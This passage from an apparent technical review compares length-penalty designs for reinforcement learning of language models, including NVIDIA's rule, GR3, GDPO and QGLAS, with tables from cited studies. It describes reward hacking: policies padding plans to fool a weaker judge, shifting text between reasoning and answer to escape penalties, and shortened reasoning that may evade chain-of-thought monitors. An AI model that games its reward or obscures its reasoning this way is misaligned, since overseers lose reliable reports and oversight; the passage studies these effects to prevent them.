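A and C have equally good answers, but A drops below B because its length lowers its reward by more than its half-point lead in quality. C gets the bonus for the shortest reasoning. D has the shortest answer, but its base reward is too low for a bonus. It still gains 0.36 from the ordinary length weights, because the quality condition applies only to the bonuses. In a group of 16 without tied rewards, four responses meet that condition.

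The centring in step 3 doesn't affect training if the trainer subtracts the group's average reward afterwards, as GRPO does. But it keeps the ordinary length weights from shifting the average reward, which makes the training logs easier to read.

Like Kimi k1.5's formula, the scaling in step 2 produces the full spread of rewards even when lengths differ only slightly. A minimum length range, such as 200 tokens, would prevent this.

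NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during this training without loss of accuracy. That suggests much of the extra reasoning was unnecessary. But the figure doesn't separate the reasoning from the answer, so it doesn't show which of the two coefficients mattered more. It also seems to describe a change within one run rather than compression as defined earlier.

### Free reasoning and a strict limit on the answer

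Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, instead let the policy reason freely but limited the length of its final answer. They trained their main policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, to write research plans. A language model first extracted a research goal and ten requirements from each of several thousand published papers. A frozen copy of the starting policy then checked each plan against the requirements.

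In early experiments, the plans became much longer during training. The researchers expected this because longer plans tend to meet more requirements and language-model judges tend to favour length. They therefore used this reward:

reward = share of requirements satisfied − 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks its enclosing tags

The penalty equals the full range of the rubric score, so a 751-word plan that satisfies every requirement scores 0, the same as a 750-word plan that satisfies none. The starting model followed the format in more than 99% of validation samples, so the limit mainly served to keep plans from growing.

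A limit well below the policy's usual length would be riskier. If only one plan in a group of eight met the limit and the other seven all received the same lower score, GRPO would give that one plan an advantage of about +2.6, even if it were poor. A designer who wants shorter answers should lower the limit in stages.

The reasoning was in effect limited too, because the main policy could write at most 2,048 tokens in total. A 750-word plan uses roughly 1,000 of them. If the reasoning used all 2,048, generation would stop before the closing tag, and the missing tag would presumably trigger the full penalty.

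Goel and colleagues also compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The thinking version had a limit of 8,192 tokens but performed about the same as the ordinary version with a limit of 2,048, and each training step took twice as long. They suspect that the model's earlier training on mathematics and coding taught it little about using extra reasoning for plans, but they expect thinking to help at larger scale.

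### What the experts thought of the plans

To test the main model, 25 machine-learning experts compared its plans with the starting model's on 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model in 70% of comparisons, and its average score was 7.89 out of 10 against 7.31. The results varied by criterion:

| Criterion | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
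| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The feasibility question was which plan had fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity. The trained model lost on this question even though its plans had to stay within 750 words. The word limit limits the amount of padding in an answer, but the policy can still fill the available space with detail the reader doesn't need.

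This got worse as training continued. The starting model kept giving the plans higher grades, but after about step 120 the grades from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger judge not used in training, stopped rising. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers think may have fooled the weaker judge. They used the checkpoint from step 100 instead, and stopping early helped control the padding.

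The evidence is weaker outside machine learning, where the researchers relied on language-model judges. Rubric scores improved for plans in medicine and other sciences. When the judges were asked to choose the better plan, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained models, but Claude 4 Sonnet preferred the starting model about 70% of the time. The ablations changed the rubric, the judge and the KL penalty but kept the word limit, so the experts' 70% preference for the trained model reflects the whole training recipe, not the word limit alone.

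The pilot run described earlier can help choose between NVIDIA's approach and this one. If longer reasoning doesn't improve the rubric score or correctness among responses to the same prompt, a penalty on reasoning should save tokens without lowering either one much. If longer reasoning does improve them, it makes more sense to limit only the answer.

### Three ways to set the answer limit

A fixed word limit works best when every prompt calls for an answer of similar length. If the prompts vary, a limit of 750 words may be right for a research plan but far too long for a factual question.

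One solution is to scale the limit to a reference answer. Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, trained vision-language models to answer questions using stored images and text from an agent's past activity. A judge compared each answer with the reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If L is the number of words in the answer and G the number in the reference, the length term is

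−½ × min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / (2G))

An answer can be up to twice as long as the reference without any deduction. Beyond that, the deduction grows steadily to its maximum of 0.5 at four times the reference length. Shortening an even longer answer therefore reduces the deduction only if it brings the answer below four times the reference length.

The penalty is also too strict when the reference is very short. If the reference is just "Yes", a two-word answer gets no penalty, but a four-word answer loses the full 0.5. A minimum allowance of perhaps 20 words would leave room for a normal sentence.

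The judge in this study is also instructed to deduct points for filler, giving 0.75 to an answer that has all the correct information but includes unnecessary text. If that answer is three times as long as the reference, the length term subtracts another 0.25 for the same extra text, leaving 0.5.

When the models received the right evidence, reinforcement learning alone raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version from 62.4% to 73.7%, so the length term evidently did not prevent a large improvement. But the models were evaluated with thinking switched off, so the experiment provides little information about how such a limit affects hidden reasoning.

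Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a range around the reference length and penalised answers on either side of it. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate individual people. The model reads a person's earlier messages, writes some reasoning and then writes the person's next reply. A judge compares that reply with the real one and rates which is more likely to be human. If r is the length of the generated reply divided by the length of the real one, the penalty is

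λ_short × max(0, (r_min − r) / r_min) + λ_long × max(0, (r − r_max) / r_max), up to a maximum

| Setting | Reddit comments | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Range without a penalty | 0.8 to 1.1 times the real reply | 0.6 to 1.4 times the real reply |
| Weight for short replies | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Weight for long replies | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Maximum penalty | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The greater weight for short replies partly makes up for an imbalance in the formula. The fraction for short replies can never exceed 1, even if the reply is empty, while the fraction for long replies keeps growing with length. The penalties are substantial compared with the judge's reward, which never exceeds two thirds in this study. The maximum penalty for chat messages is 60% of that limit.

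To compare the three designs, suppose the reference answer has 150 words. The table shows how much an answer loses at each length:

| Answer length | Fixed limit of 750 words | Threshold at twice the reference | Range, Reddit settings | Range, chat settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 150 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 words | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 450 words | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
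| 600 words | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 800 words | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Only the range penalises the 50-word answer. This penalty makes sense for imitation, where a reply of the wrong length is less convincing. In most other tasks, an answer that is too short already loses rubric points for missing content. A minimum length is still useful if the rubric mainly lists errors to avoid, as in the training by Weir and colleagues.

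When human readers chose between real chat messages and those written by Wang and colleagues' trained model, they picked the model's 57% of the time, compared with 49% before reinforcement learning. On Reddit, the figure rose from 41% to 50%. These gains come from the judge's reward and the length penalty together. The judge's instructions also list length as part of a person's style, so its score already depends partly on length.

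Both reference-based designs assume that the reference has a sensible length, which isn't always true. In the research-plan study, a language model wrote reference solutions from the original papers. Goel and colleagues found these solutions vague. The solutions satisfied only 24.1% of the requirements, compared with 29.7% for plans from a trained 4-billion-parameter policy. A limit based on these references would have been set by the length of poor answers. Designers should grade the references with their own rubric before using them to set a limit.

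### Text can move to the part with the weaker penalty

One advantage of a single token count over separate limits is that moving text between the reasoning and the answer doesn't change the total. If the two parts have different penalties, the policy can increase its reward by moving text instead of removing it.

If the penalty applies only to the reasoning, the policy can end its reasoning early and continue working in the answer. This may not hurt correctness at all, because a language model can use everything it has already written in either part. The logged reasoning would be much shorter, but the user would have to read through the working to find the result.

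If the length limit applies only to the answer, the model can move text into the reasoning. Much of this is harmless because drafts and calculations belong there, but it is a problem when the answer refers to a derivation the user can't see or leaves out a necessary explanation. A judge that reads only the answer can notice the gap, while one that also reads the reasoning may give credit for material the user never sees. The judge should therefore read exactly the text that counts toward the limit.

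NVIDIA's rule penalises the length of both the reasoning and the answer, but it can still penalise a token more in one part than in the other. In the four-response example, reasoning lengths differ by up to 4,000 tokens and answer lengths by up to 500. Each range is worth half a point, so an extra 100 tokens lower the score by 0.0125 in the reasoning and by 0.1 in the answer. If response B moved 200 tokens from its answer to its reasoning, it would gain 0.175 on every other response without getting any shorter. We can't tell from the combined 30% reduction that NVIDIA reports whether responses shifted tokens in this way.

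A designer can estimate the effect by comparing two runs that differ only in the length term:

share that may have moved = growth of the part with the weaker penalty / reduction in the other part

Suppose a penalty on reasoning cuts it from 3,000 to 2,000 tokens while the average answer grows from 400 to 700. Up to 300 of the 1,000 tokens cut from the reasoning, or 30%, may have moved into the answer. The true share could be lower, since the answers may have grown for another reason. Reading some of them would help show whether they contain working that used to be in the reasoning.

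Training examples can also discourage the model from carrying on its reasoning in the answer. Before reinforcement learning, NVIDIA cut off 3% of the reasoning traces in its supervised data at various lengths and followed each with the original answer. It did this so that users could set a reasoning budget, but the examples also show the model how to give a normal answer after unfinished reasoning, which should make it less likely to keep reasoning there. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, telling their model in the prompt not to include any reasoning after the marker that starts the reply.

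### Shorter reasoning may be harder to follow

Developers sometimes read a model's reasoning, or have another model monitor it, to find mistakes or signs of misconduct. A length penalty could make this easier by removing repetition, or harder by leading the policy to skip steps or write in shorthand. If the judge never reads the reasoning, the reward doesn't directly discourage those shortcuts.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a way to check. It grades reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales:

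- *Legibility* measures whether someone with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning without outside help. Confused reasoning and wrong turns don't lower the score, but switching to a different language from the prompt does.
- *Coverage* measures whether the reasoning includes every step needed to reach the final answer. Someone with the user's expertise should be able to get there without filling in any non-trivial step.

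The two scores are independent. Reasoning in a language the user can't read could still get full marks for coverage if a translation contained every step.

Shorthand would mainly lower the legibility score, while skipped steps would lower the coverage score. Coverage would also fall if the policy moved its working into the answer, even though the user could read it there. Leaving out trivial arithmetic shouldn't affect either score, so the scales are suitable for judging reasoning shortened by a length penalty.

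NVIDIA reports verbosity and accuracy for its length control, but neither measures whether the remaining reasoning is easy to follow. To find out, a designer could grade the reasoning from two otherwise identical runs, one with the length term and one without. The method grades only correct responses. If the length term makes the policy fail more of the hard problems, its correct responses will come from easier ones, so the comparison should include only prompts that both policies solve. If coverage falls on those prompts while legibility holds steady, the designer should first check whether the missing steps have moved into the answer. If they haven't, the penalty on reasoning is probably too strong if anyone needs to monitor the model.

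## Add a length term to graded judge scores

With separate limits set for the reasoning and the answer, a designer still has to decide how to combine length and quality in the reward. Most designs for checkable answers apply the length penalty only to correct responses, but rubric and reward-model scores don't clearly separate correct from wrong.

### Why "penalise only correct responses" doesn't carry over

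Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, point out that a right-or-wrong check helps a length penalty in two ways. It identifies the responses that should get shorter, and it gives them all the same task reward, so favouring the shortest does not lower quality. When responses get graded scores instead, the shorter one is often slightly worse.

Using a rubric-score threshold instead can give a slightly worse answer a higher reward. Suppose the penalty kL/8000, with k = 0.5, applies only to responses with a rubric score of at least 0.65. In the four-response example, B has a rubric score of 0.70 and 3,000 tokens, so its reward drops from 1.35 to 1.16. A correct response of the same length with a score of 0.64 would keep its full reward of 1.32. A fixed threshold also means different things on different prompts, since 0.65 may be poor for an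 easy question and excellent for a hard one.

While developing Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li and colleagues tried penalising length only for responses that scored above a chosen threshold. They tested this in chat training with a reward model. Every threshold they tried led to a lower task reward than plain GRPO, and responses shrank below the starting model's usual length.

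A correctness check on the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because A, B and C in the example are all correct. The length term would apply to all three and still compete with their rubric scores.

The table shows the advantages of those three responses, without D, under four ways of combining length and quality:

| Method | A: q = 0.90, 6,000 tokens | B: q = 0.70, 3,000 tokens | C: q = 0.60, 1,500 tokens |
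|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | +1.34 | −0.27 | −1.07 |
| Added penalty, k = 0.5 | −1.34 | +0.27 | +1.07 |
| Each reward normalised separately (GDPO), rubric and length both weighted 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by a length factor (GR3), α = 0.33 | −1.29 | +0.15 | +1.14 |
| Advantage adjusted afterwards (QGLAS) | +1.34 | −0.27 | −1.07 |

### Adding the length term

An added term has the form

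reward = R + λS

where R is the task reward, S is a score that rises as the response gets shorter, and λ is a weight. The penalty kL/8000 is one example. At k = 0.5 it outweighs A's lead in rubric score, so A's advantage flips from +1.34 to −1.34.

Li and colleagues object that the policy can earn λS without doing the task. This could happen in the example if there were no correctness reward. A would earn 0.45 for its rubric score and lose 0.375 for length, leaving 0.075. An empty answer with a rubric score of 0.20, like the one in the first section, would earn more, 0.10.

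In their experiment, added length terms made responses shrink quickly and the task reward fall, whatever the weight. Kimi k1.5's term also made training collapse, which they blame on adding length without a proper gate. But their general case against adding length terms is too strong, because LASER kept or improved accuracy with an added bonus, and NVIDIA reports no loss of accuracy with its own added rule. A correctness reward also removes the worst shortcut, because an empty answer then loses a full point, but it doesn't stop the policy from trading rubric score for brevity among correct answers.

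### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, keep the sum but change the order of the calculation. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

advantage on reward j = (reward j − group mean of reward j) / (group standard deviation of reward j)

combined advantage = w₁ × advantage on reward 1 + w₂ × advantage on reward 2 + …

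A last step normalises the combined advantages over the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

The argument for this order starts with a group of two responses scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one or two. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for passing both as for passing one. Rubric totals rarely tie like this, but *BalCapRL* (2026) proves a version for continuous rewards, in which adding first gives the same advantage to any two responses in a group with the same weighted total, however differently they earned it. This is a problem only if the weights don't express the trade-off the designer wants, because otherwise responses with equal totals should get equal advantages.

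GDPO gives every reward the same spread within each group, whatever its original range. In the example, if the trainer adds the rewards before normalising them, the length penalty outweighs the rubric once k exceeds 0.267. If the trainer normalises them separately, the penalty outweighs the rubric only when its weight is larger. At weights of 0.5 each, the two cancel exactly because the rubric score rises linearly with length in this example.

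Giving each reward the same spread makes the weights easier to interpret, but GDPO magnifies trivial differences in each reward, including judge noise, just as GRPO magnifies them in the total reward.

Separate normalisation can also weaken the correctness reward. With the wrong response D back in the group, no length term, and weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for the rubric, adding the rewards before normalising gives C an advantage of +0.41. GDPO gives C an advantage of −0.09, so training would suppress a correct response because it has the lowest rubric score.

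The practitioner logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) describe this kind of dilution. None of four GDPO variants beat a baseline that made the extra rewards conditional on correctness. One variant ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the logs are weak evidence against the method. *Two is better than one* (2026) found the opposite with two rewards that need no answer key. Normalising the rewards separately kept accuracy at its peak through training. When the rewards were added before normalising, accuracy peaked early and drifted down because the reward with the larger variance dominated the sum. Separate normalisation therefore seems most useful when the rewards matter about equally but have very different ranges.

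### What GDPO's experiments show about length

Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems with two equally weighted rewards. One was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME and, in brackets, the share of responses over 4,000 tokens:

| Model and length reward | Starting model | GRPO | GDPO |
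|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, any short response | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, any short response | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, any short response | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, short and correct responses only | 55.4% (85.6%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

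GDPO beat GRPO in all four rows, though not on every test; for example, GRPO was slightly ahead on MATH with the 7B model. With the plain length reward, GDPO's AIME accuracy stayed below the starting model's each time. Under both methods, the 1.5B policy took about 100 steps to learn to stay within 4,000 tokens, and its correctness reward dropped during those steps.

On the 7B model, lowering the weight of the length reward had little effect until the weight reached 0.25. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points under either method. Making the length reward conditional on correctness worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, although many more responses exceeded the length limit.

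None of these experiments used a rubric or a reward model. The closest to a graded score was a coding run that rewarded the share of tests passed and gave the length reward only to code that earned full marks by passing every test. GDPO raised the pass rate on all four coding benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points, with a similar rate of overlong responses. Few answers graded on a long rubric earn full marks, so a length reward that requires them would rarely apply.

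The earlier advice to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation had a drawback in a tool-calling experiment, where the format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3. Without the division, a 1.5B policy learned to make better tool calls, but none of its outputs had the right format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO, averaged over five runs. The format reward was probably too small relative to the correctness reward. A designer who removes the division should first give each reward a range that matches its importance.

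### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

GR3 multiplies instead of adding:

reward = R × 1 / (1 + αL/L̄)

where L̄ is the group's average length. At α = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its task reward, one of half that length keeps 86%, and one of twice that length keeps 60%. A response with a task reward of zero earns nothing however short it is, so the empty-answer shortcut disappears unless the rubric gives free credit.

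For right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying is equivalent to penalising only correct responses. For graded rewards, Li and colleagues show that the difference between a response's shaped reward and the group average has three parts. With S as the length factor, μ as a group mean and cov(R, S) as the covariance of R and S, it equals

R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − cov(R, S)

R scales the first part, the length signal, so the pressure to be short is weak for poor responses and increases with quality.

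In the example, dividing the task rewards by 1.5 to scale them to between 0 and 1 gives 0.967 for A, 0.900 for B and 0.867 for C. At α = 0.33, A's length part is −0.122 and its quality part is +0.042. The covariance part adds 0.004, so A ends up 0.075 below average, with an advantage of −1.29. To match C, A would need a task reward 37% higher than C's, but its reward is only 12% higher.

Dividing by 1.5 doesn't affect these advantages, but adding a constant would. The correctness reward of 1 that all three responses share cancels out in plain GRPO, but in GR3 it increases the amount that each response can lose through length. If R were the rubric score alone, A's advantage would stay positive until α reached 0.47, but with the correctness reward included, it turns negative at 0.093. Adding a correctness reward to a rubric reward may therefore require a much smaller α. Negative rewards are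 a separate problem because they make the factor favour longer responses.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a cruder multiplier that sets the whole reward to zero when a response exceeds its task's maximum length. Below that maximum, length doesn't affect the reward, so the rule doesn't encourage shorter responses.

### How GR3 chooses its strength

Li and colleagues recognise that a strong penalty could discourage the policy's best answers. They run a short calibration phase and pick the largest α that almost always satisfies

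highest task reward in the group / (1 + α) ≥ average shaped reward

This test rules out a negative advantage only for a hypothetical response with the highest task reward and average length. The example passes the test, with 0.727 on the left and 0.693 on the right, but the actual best response, A, still has a negative advantage because it is much longer than average.

A stricter rule would require every top-scoring response to keep a positive advantage. Li and colleagues prove that this is impossible when nearly all responses in a group earn the maximum, because some of them must be longer than the rest. They drop groups in which every response earns the maximum. *APR* (2026) recommends a similar filter so that length alone can't cause an update. These filters help less with graded rewards, since a group stays in training even if its scores differ by only 0.01.

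### GR3 on mathematics, code and chat

The table gives scores and average tokens from Li and colleagues' experiments. The first three rows use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with automatic checks. The last three use Qwen3 models with thinking switched off, trained with a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2:

| Test | Starting model | Plain GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 / 13,213 | 57.1 / 11,079 | 60.1 / 7,923 |
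| MATH500 | 92.1 / 3,994 | 92.1 / 5,006 | 94.0 / 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.7 / 11,496 | 42.4 / 10,956 | 41.6 / 7,504 |
| Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 77.2 / 1,171 | 90.6 / 2,343 | 92.8 / 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | 50.2 / 778 | 53.5 / 1,670 | 55.8 / 765 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | 40.1 / 737 | 33.9 / 1,993 | 44.1 / 859 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, GR3 scored higher than plain GRPO with half the tokens, and its answers were almost exactly as long as the starting model's. The Arena-Hard scores were not corrected for length, so any preference the judge had for long answers would have favoured plain GRPO. On AlpacaEval, where the scores were corrected for length, the 4B model trained with plain GRPO scored lower than it had before training.

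Li and colleagues call GR3's length control lossless. Their mathematics and chat results support that, and the small losses on code could be due to chance. They suggest that shorter responses concentrate the reward on the steps that matter, which could explain the gains over GRPO. Their only evidence for this explanation is sample responses.

The mathematics and code runs used a penalty strength of α = 0.33, about 250 times the 0.00133 used in the chat runs. At 0.00133, a response of twice the average length loses about 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. Such a small penalty can matter only when the rewards in a group are nearly equal and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences between them.

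That is plausible in the chat runs. Those runs passed the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score through a sigmoid function, which flattens out near 1. Once the policy clearly beat the reference, differences in quality would have barely changed the reward, and length would have determined the advantages. This would also explain why responses first grew and later shrank during chat training. This is an inference, but it means a designer shouldn't copy 0.33 from the mathematics runs into a chat run, or 0.00133 into a run with a different reward scale.

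### Adjusting advantages computed from quality alone

Weng and colleagues take length out of the reward altogether. Their method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), computes each advantage from quality and then adds a bonus to some of the positive ones:

new advantage = quality advantage + λh

The number h is zero for any response with a zero or negative quality advantage. For the others,

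h = (L_ref − L) / (0.5 × L_ref), clipped to the range from 0 to 1

where L_ref is the average length of the responses with positive advantages. A response at half that length or less gets the full bonus, and one longer than L_ref gets no bonus and no penalty.

The strength λ depends on how far apart the good responses are:

λ = β × s_all / σ

β = 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − s₊ / s_all), with the ratio s₊ / s_all capped at 1

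Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's quality rewards, s_all is the gap between the highest reward and the 25th percentile, and s₊ is the gap between the best and worst responses with positive advantages. β approaches 0.6 when those responses are nearly tied, which gives brevity more weight, and falls towards 0.3 when they differ widely. When the trainer doesn't divide advantages by σ, QGLAS leaves σ out too.

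In the group of A, B and C, only A is above average, so its own length is the reference and it gets no bonus. QGLAS keeps A's sign here only because it makes no adjustment. Having a single above-average response should be rare in larger groups. In training with a rubric judge and 16 responses per prompt, 99% of groups had at least four above-average responses.

With D in the group, all three correct responses are above average. L_ref is 3,500, s_all is 0.375, s₊ is 0.15, β is 0.48 and λ is 0.43. A stays at +0.77 and D at −1.72, while B rises from +0.53 to +0.65 and C from +0.41 to +0.84. Training still reinforces A, but it reinforces C more, so A can become less common relative to C.

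### How often a length term reverses the sign

Reversals like A's can affect any response with only a small lead in quality. Graded scores therefore strengthen Li and colleagues' objection in *DRPO* that long correct responses can get negative advantages. To measure the effect, Weng and colleagues applied GR3 with α = 0.3 to responses saved during training, using both the original graded scores and the same scores converted to pass or fail. They tried four pass marks: an above-average score, or a place in the top 25%, 50% or 75% of the group.

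| Source of the quality score | Reversed advantages, graded | Reversed advantages, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Rubric judge | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Judge giving one overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Nearly one in five advantages changed sign with the rubric judge, the highest rate of any source. The sources aren't strictly comparable, though, because the reward-model responses came from a policy already trained with GR3, while the others came from policies trained without a length term.

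The nearly fortyfold difference between the averages also depends partly on the comparison's setup. Every pass mark leaves some failures with a reward of zero, which lowers the average reward. Even if 75% of the group passes, a passing response's advantage changes sign only if the response is about 2.4 times the average length. Real training with a correctness reward also produces groups in which every response is correct, and a length term always makes some advantages negative in those groups. The comparison therefore shows that graded scores are fragile, but it doesn't show that correctness rewards are almost immune.

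### A comparison at equal compression

Weng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 13,000 prompts for writing, decision support and instruction following. The main runs used the same Skywork reward model as GR3's chat experiments. For each method, they measured what share of the quality gained by training without a length term survived. The score is an average over an instruction-following test called IFBench and two parts of Arena-Hard, one with hard prompts and one with creative writing:

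| Method | Qwen3-4B: score / tokens | Gain kept | Compression | GLM-4.7-Flash: score / tokens | Gain kept | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.46 / 3,792 | – | – | 42.95 / 6,571 | – | – |
| Quality alone | 32.04 / 4,207 | 100% | 0% | 60.30 / 7,199 | 100% | 0% |
| GR3 | 29.20 / 2,824 | 75.5% | 32.9% | 55.14 / 4,780 | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| NVIDIA's rule | 29.14 / 2,877 | 74.9% | 31.6% | 54.80 / 4,935 | 68.3% | 31.5% |
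| QGLAS | 32.28 / 2,845 | 102.0% | 32.4% | 60.03 / 4,904 | 98.4% | 31.9% |

The Qwen3-4B results are averages over three training seeds, and QGLAS beat both alternatives by at least two points with every seed. A second judge model ranked the methods in the same order, and QGLAS stayed ahead when the Arena-Hard scores were adjusted for length. The GLM results come from one run per method.

The results varied widely between tests. Most of the gain came from creative writing, where Qwen3-4B rose from 16.5 to 48.2 without a length term and to 50.5 with QGLAS. On IFBench, training with the reward model made both models worse, even without a length term. GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 53.0 to 40.1 without one and to 39.0 with QGLAS. Keeping 98.4% of the average gain therefore doesn't mean that every ability improved.

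GR3 and NVIDIA's rule kept almost the same share of the gain on Qwen3-4B at around 17%, 23% and 32% compression, although GR3 multiplies the score by a length term and NVIDIA's rule adds one. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' view that adding the length term is the main problem. The quality condition on NVIDIA's bonuses may partly explain why its rule worked.

### Why GR3 looked lossless in one study and costly in the other

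Weng and colleagues developed QGLAS and tuned the competing methods. They tried six strengths of GR3, from α = 0.1 to 0.6, and five of NVIDIA's rule. The sweep was fairly generous, since GR3 kept less of the gain than QGLAS throughout the compression range both covered. At α = 0.1, for example, GR3 kept 94.1% of the gain at 17.3% compression, while QGLAS kept 110.3% at 25.5%. Several choices could still have put GR3 at a disadvantage.

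The two studies scaled the reward differently. In GR3's own chat runs, rewards could approach 1 as the policy improved on the reference response, and the length penalty grew stronger as rewards rose. Weng and colleagues compared each response with the median of its own group, so the typical reward stayed at about 0.5, and GR3's length penalty could not remain weak until quality improved. They also turned off division by the standard deviation. Without it, Li and colleagues' chat setting of 0.00133 would have had almost no effect.

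GR3's calibration rule didn't help in this setting. All six penalty strengths satisfied the rule in at least 99.9% of groups, so it would have allowed α = 0.6, even though GR3 kept only 45.4% of the quality gain at that strength.

The methods also had different amounts of text to remove in these studies. In Li and colleagues' chat runs, plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses, and GR3 returned them to their original length. In Weng and colleagues' runs, training without a length term made Qwen3-4B's responses only 11% longer. A 32% compression therefore made responses about a quarter shorter than the starting model's, and the text removed included reasoning that may have been useful.

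The evidence for Li and colleagues' claim is strongest for length added during training. GR3 also shortened reasoning on mathematics well below the starting length without losing accuracy, but it did so with a correctness reward. QGLAS has better evidence for cuts below the starting length under a graded reward. A comparison by a third group, using each method's original settings, would be more convincing than either study.

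### Keeping the sign explains only part of the gain

To test whether reversals cause the loss, Weng and colleagues corrected them during GR3 training. Replacing each reversed advantage with zero raised the share of the gain kept from 75.5% to 86.8%, at nearly the same compression. Restoring the original advantage raised it only to 80.0%. The standard deviation between training seeds is about five percentage points, so which correction did better could be chance. With either correction, the share stayed well below that of QGLAS.

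They also removed parts of QGLAS one at a time and adjusted its strength to keep compression between 30% and 34%:

| Version of QGLAS | Share of quality gain kept |
|---|---|
| Complete | 102.0% |
| Length added to the reward instead of the advantage | 87.9% |
| Penalties for long responses as well as bonuses for short ones | 83.4% |
| Same strength in every group | 82.0% |
| Bonuses for below-average responses too | 74.6% |
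| Length added to the reward for all responses, with penalties and bonuses | 60.0% |

The version that uses the same strength in every group never reverses a sign, but it lost about as much as the version that penalises long responses. Adapting the strength to the gaps in quality therefore seems to matter as much as protecting the sign. A designer who doesn't want to implement all of QGLAS could weaken an ordinary length term in groups where the best responses differ clearly in quality.

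### Results with a rubric reward

For the rubric runs, Weng and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge and a normalised weighted sum of its verdicts as the reward. They trained only Qwen3-4B this way and kept the QGLAS settings from the reward-model runs. QGLAS shortened responses by 28.2% and kept 99.4% of the quality gain. When the same judge gave one overall score instead, QGLAS shortened responses by 29.0% and also kept 99.4% of the gain.

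These runs support using QGLAS with a rubric, but they don't show that it beats GR3 or NVIDIA's rule there, because they compare it only with training that has no length term. GR3 might do worse with a rubric than with a reward model, given how often it reversed advantages on the saved rubric responses, but nobody has compared the two in training.

Changing the source of the quality reward affected IFBench and creative writing scores more than adding QGLAS did. Without a length term, the rubric reward raised IFBench from 29.2 to 33.1, whereas the reward model lowered it to 26.9. Creative writing improved with both rewards, but only to 28.9 with the rubric, compared with 48.2 with the reward model.

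### Choosing a method for three rewards

None of these experiments combines a correctness reward, a rubric score and a length term for the same response, so any choice for that case rests on inference. QGLAS is a reasonable starting point if the team can change the advantage calculation. It needs to restrict the length bonus to correct responses, because otherwise, in a group where every response is wrong, those with above-average rubric scores would earn bonuses for brevity. The quality advantage can then come from the correctness and rubric rewards together.

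If the training library accepts only one reward per response, subtracting a small length penalty from the rewards of correct responses is easier to control than GR3, because adding a constant to the reward changes the strength of GR3's penalty. Before training, the designer can apply the rule to the responses saved from the pilot run, count how many advantages change sign, and read some of those responses to see whether the rule mostly penalizes useful detail or filler.

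A designer may reasonably want the reversal in the example, having decided that A's higher rubric score isn't worth the extra tokens. An added penalty can implement that choice, but QGLAS can't, because it always uses quality to choose which responses to reinforce. Weng and colleagues state that their method assumes the quality reward is already a good guide. If A earned its higher score with filler, QGLAS would keep reinforcing the filler, and the designer would have to correct the rubric.

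## Rewrite rubric criteria that reward padding

If an irrelevant paragraph raises the rubric score, a length penalty must be strong enough to cancel that gain, and a penalty that strong also cuts useful text. Correcting the rubric removes the gain itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most direct test of whether shorter answers can make up for a faulty rubric.

### Coverage and appropriateness

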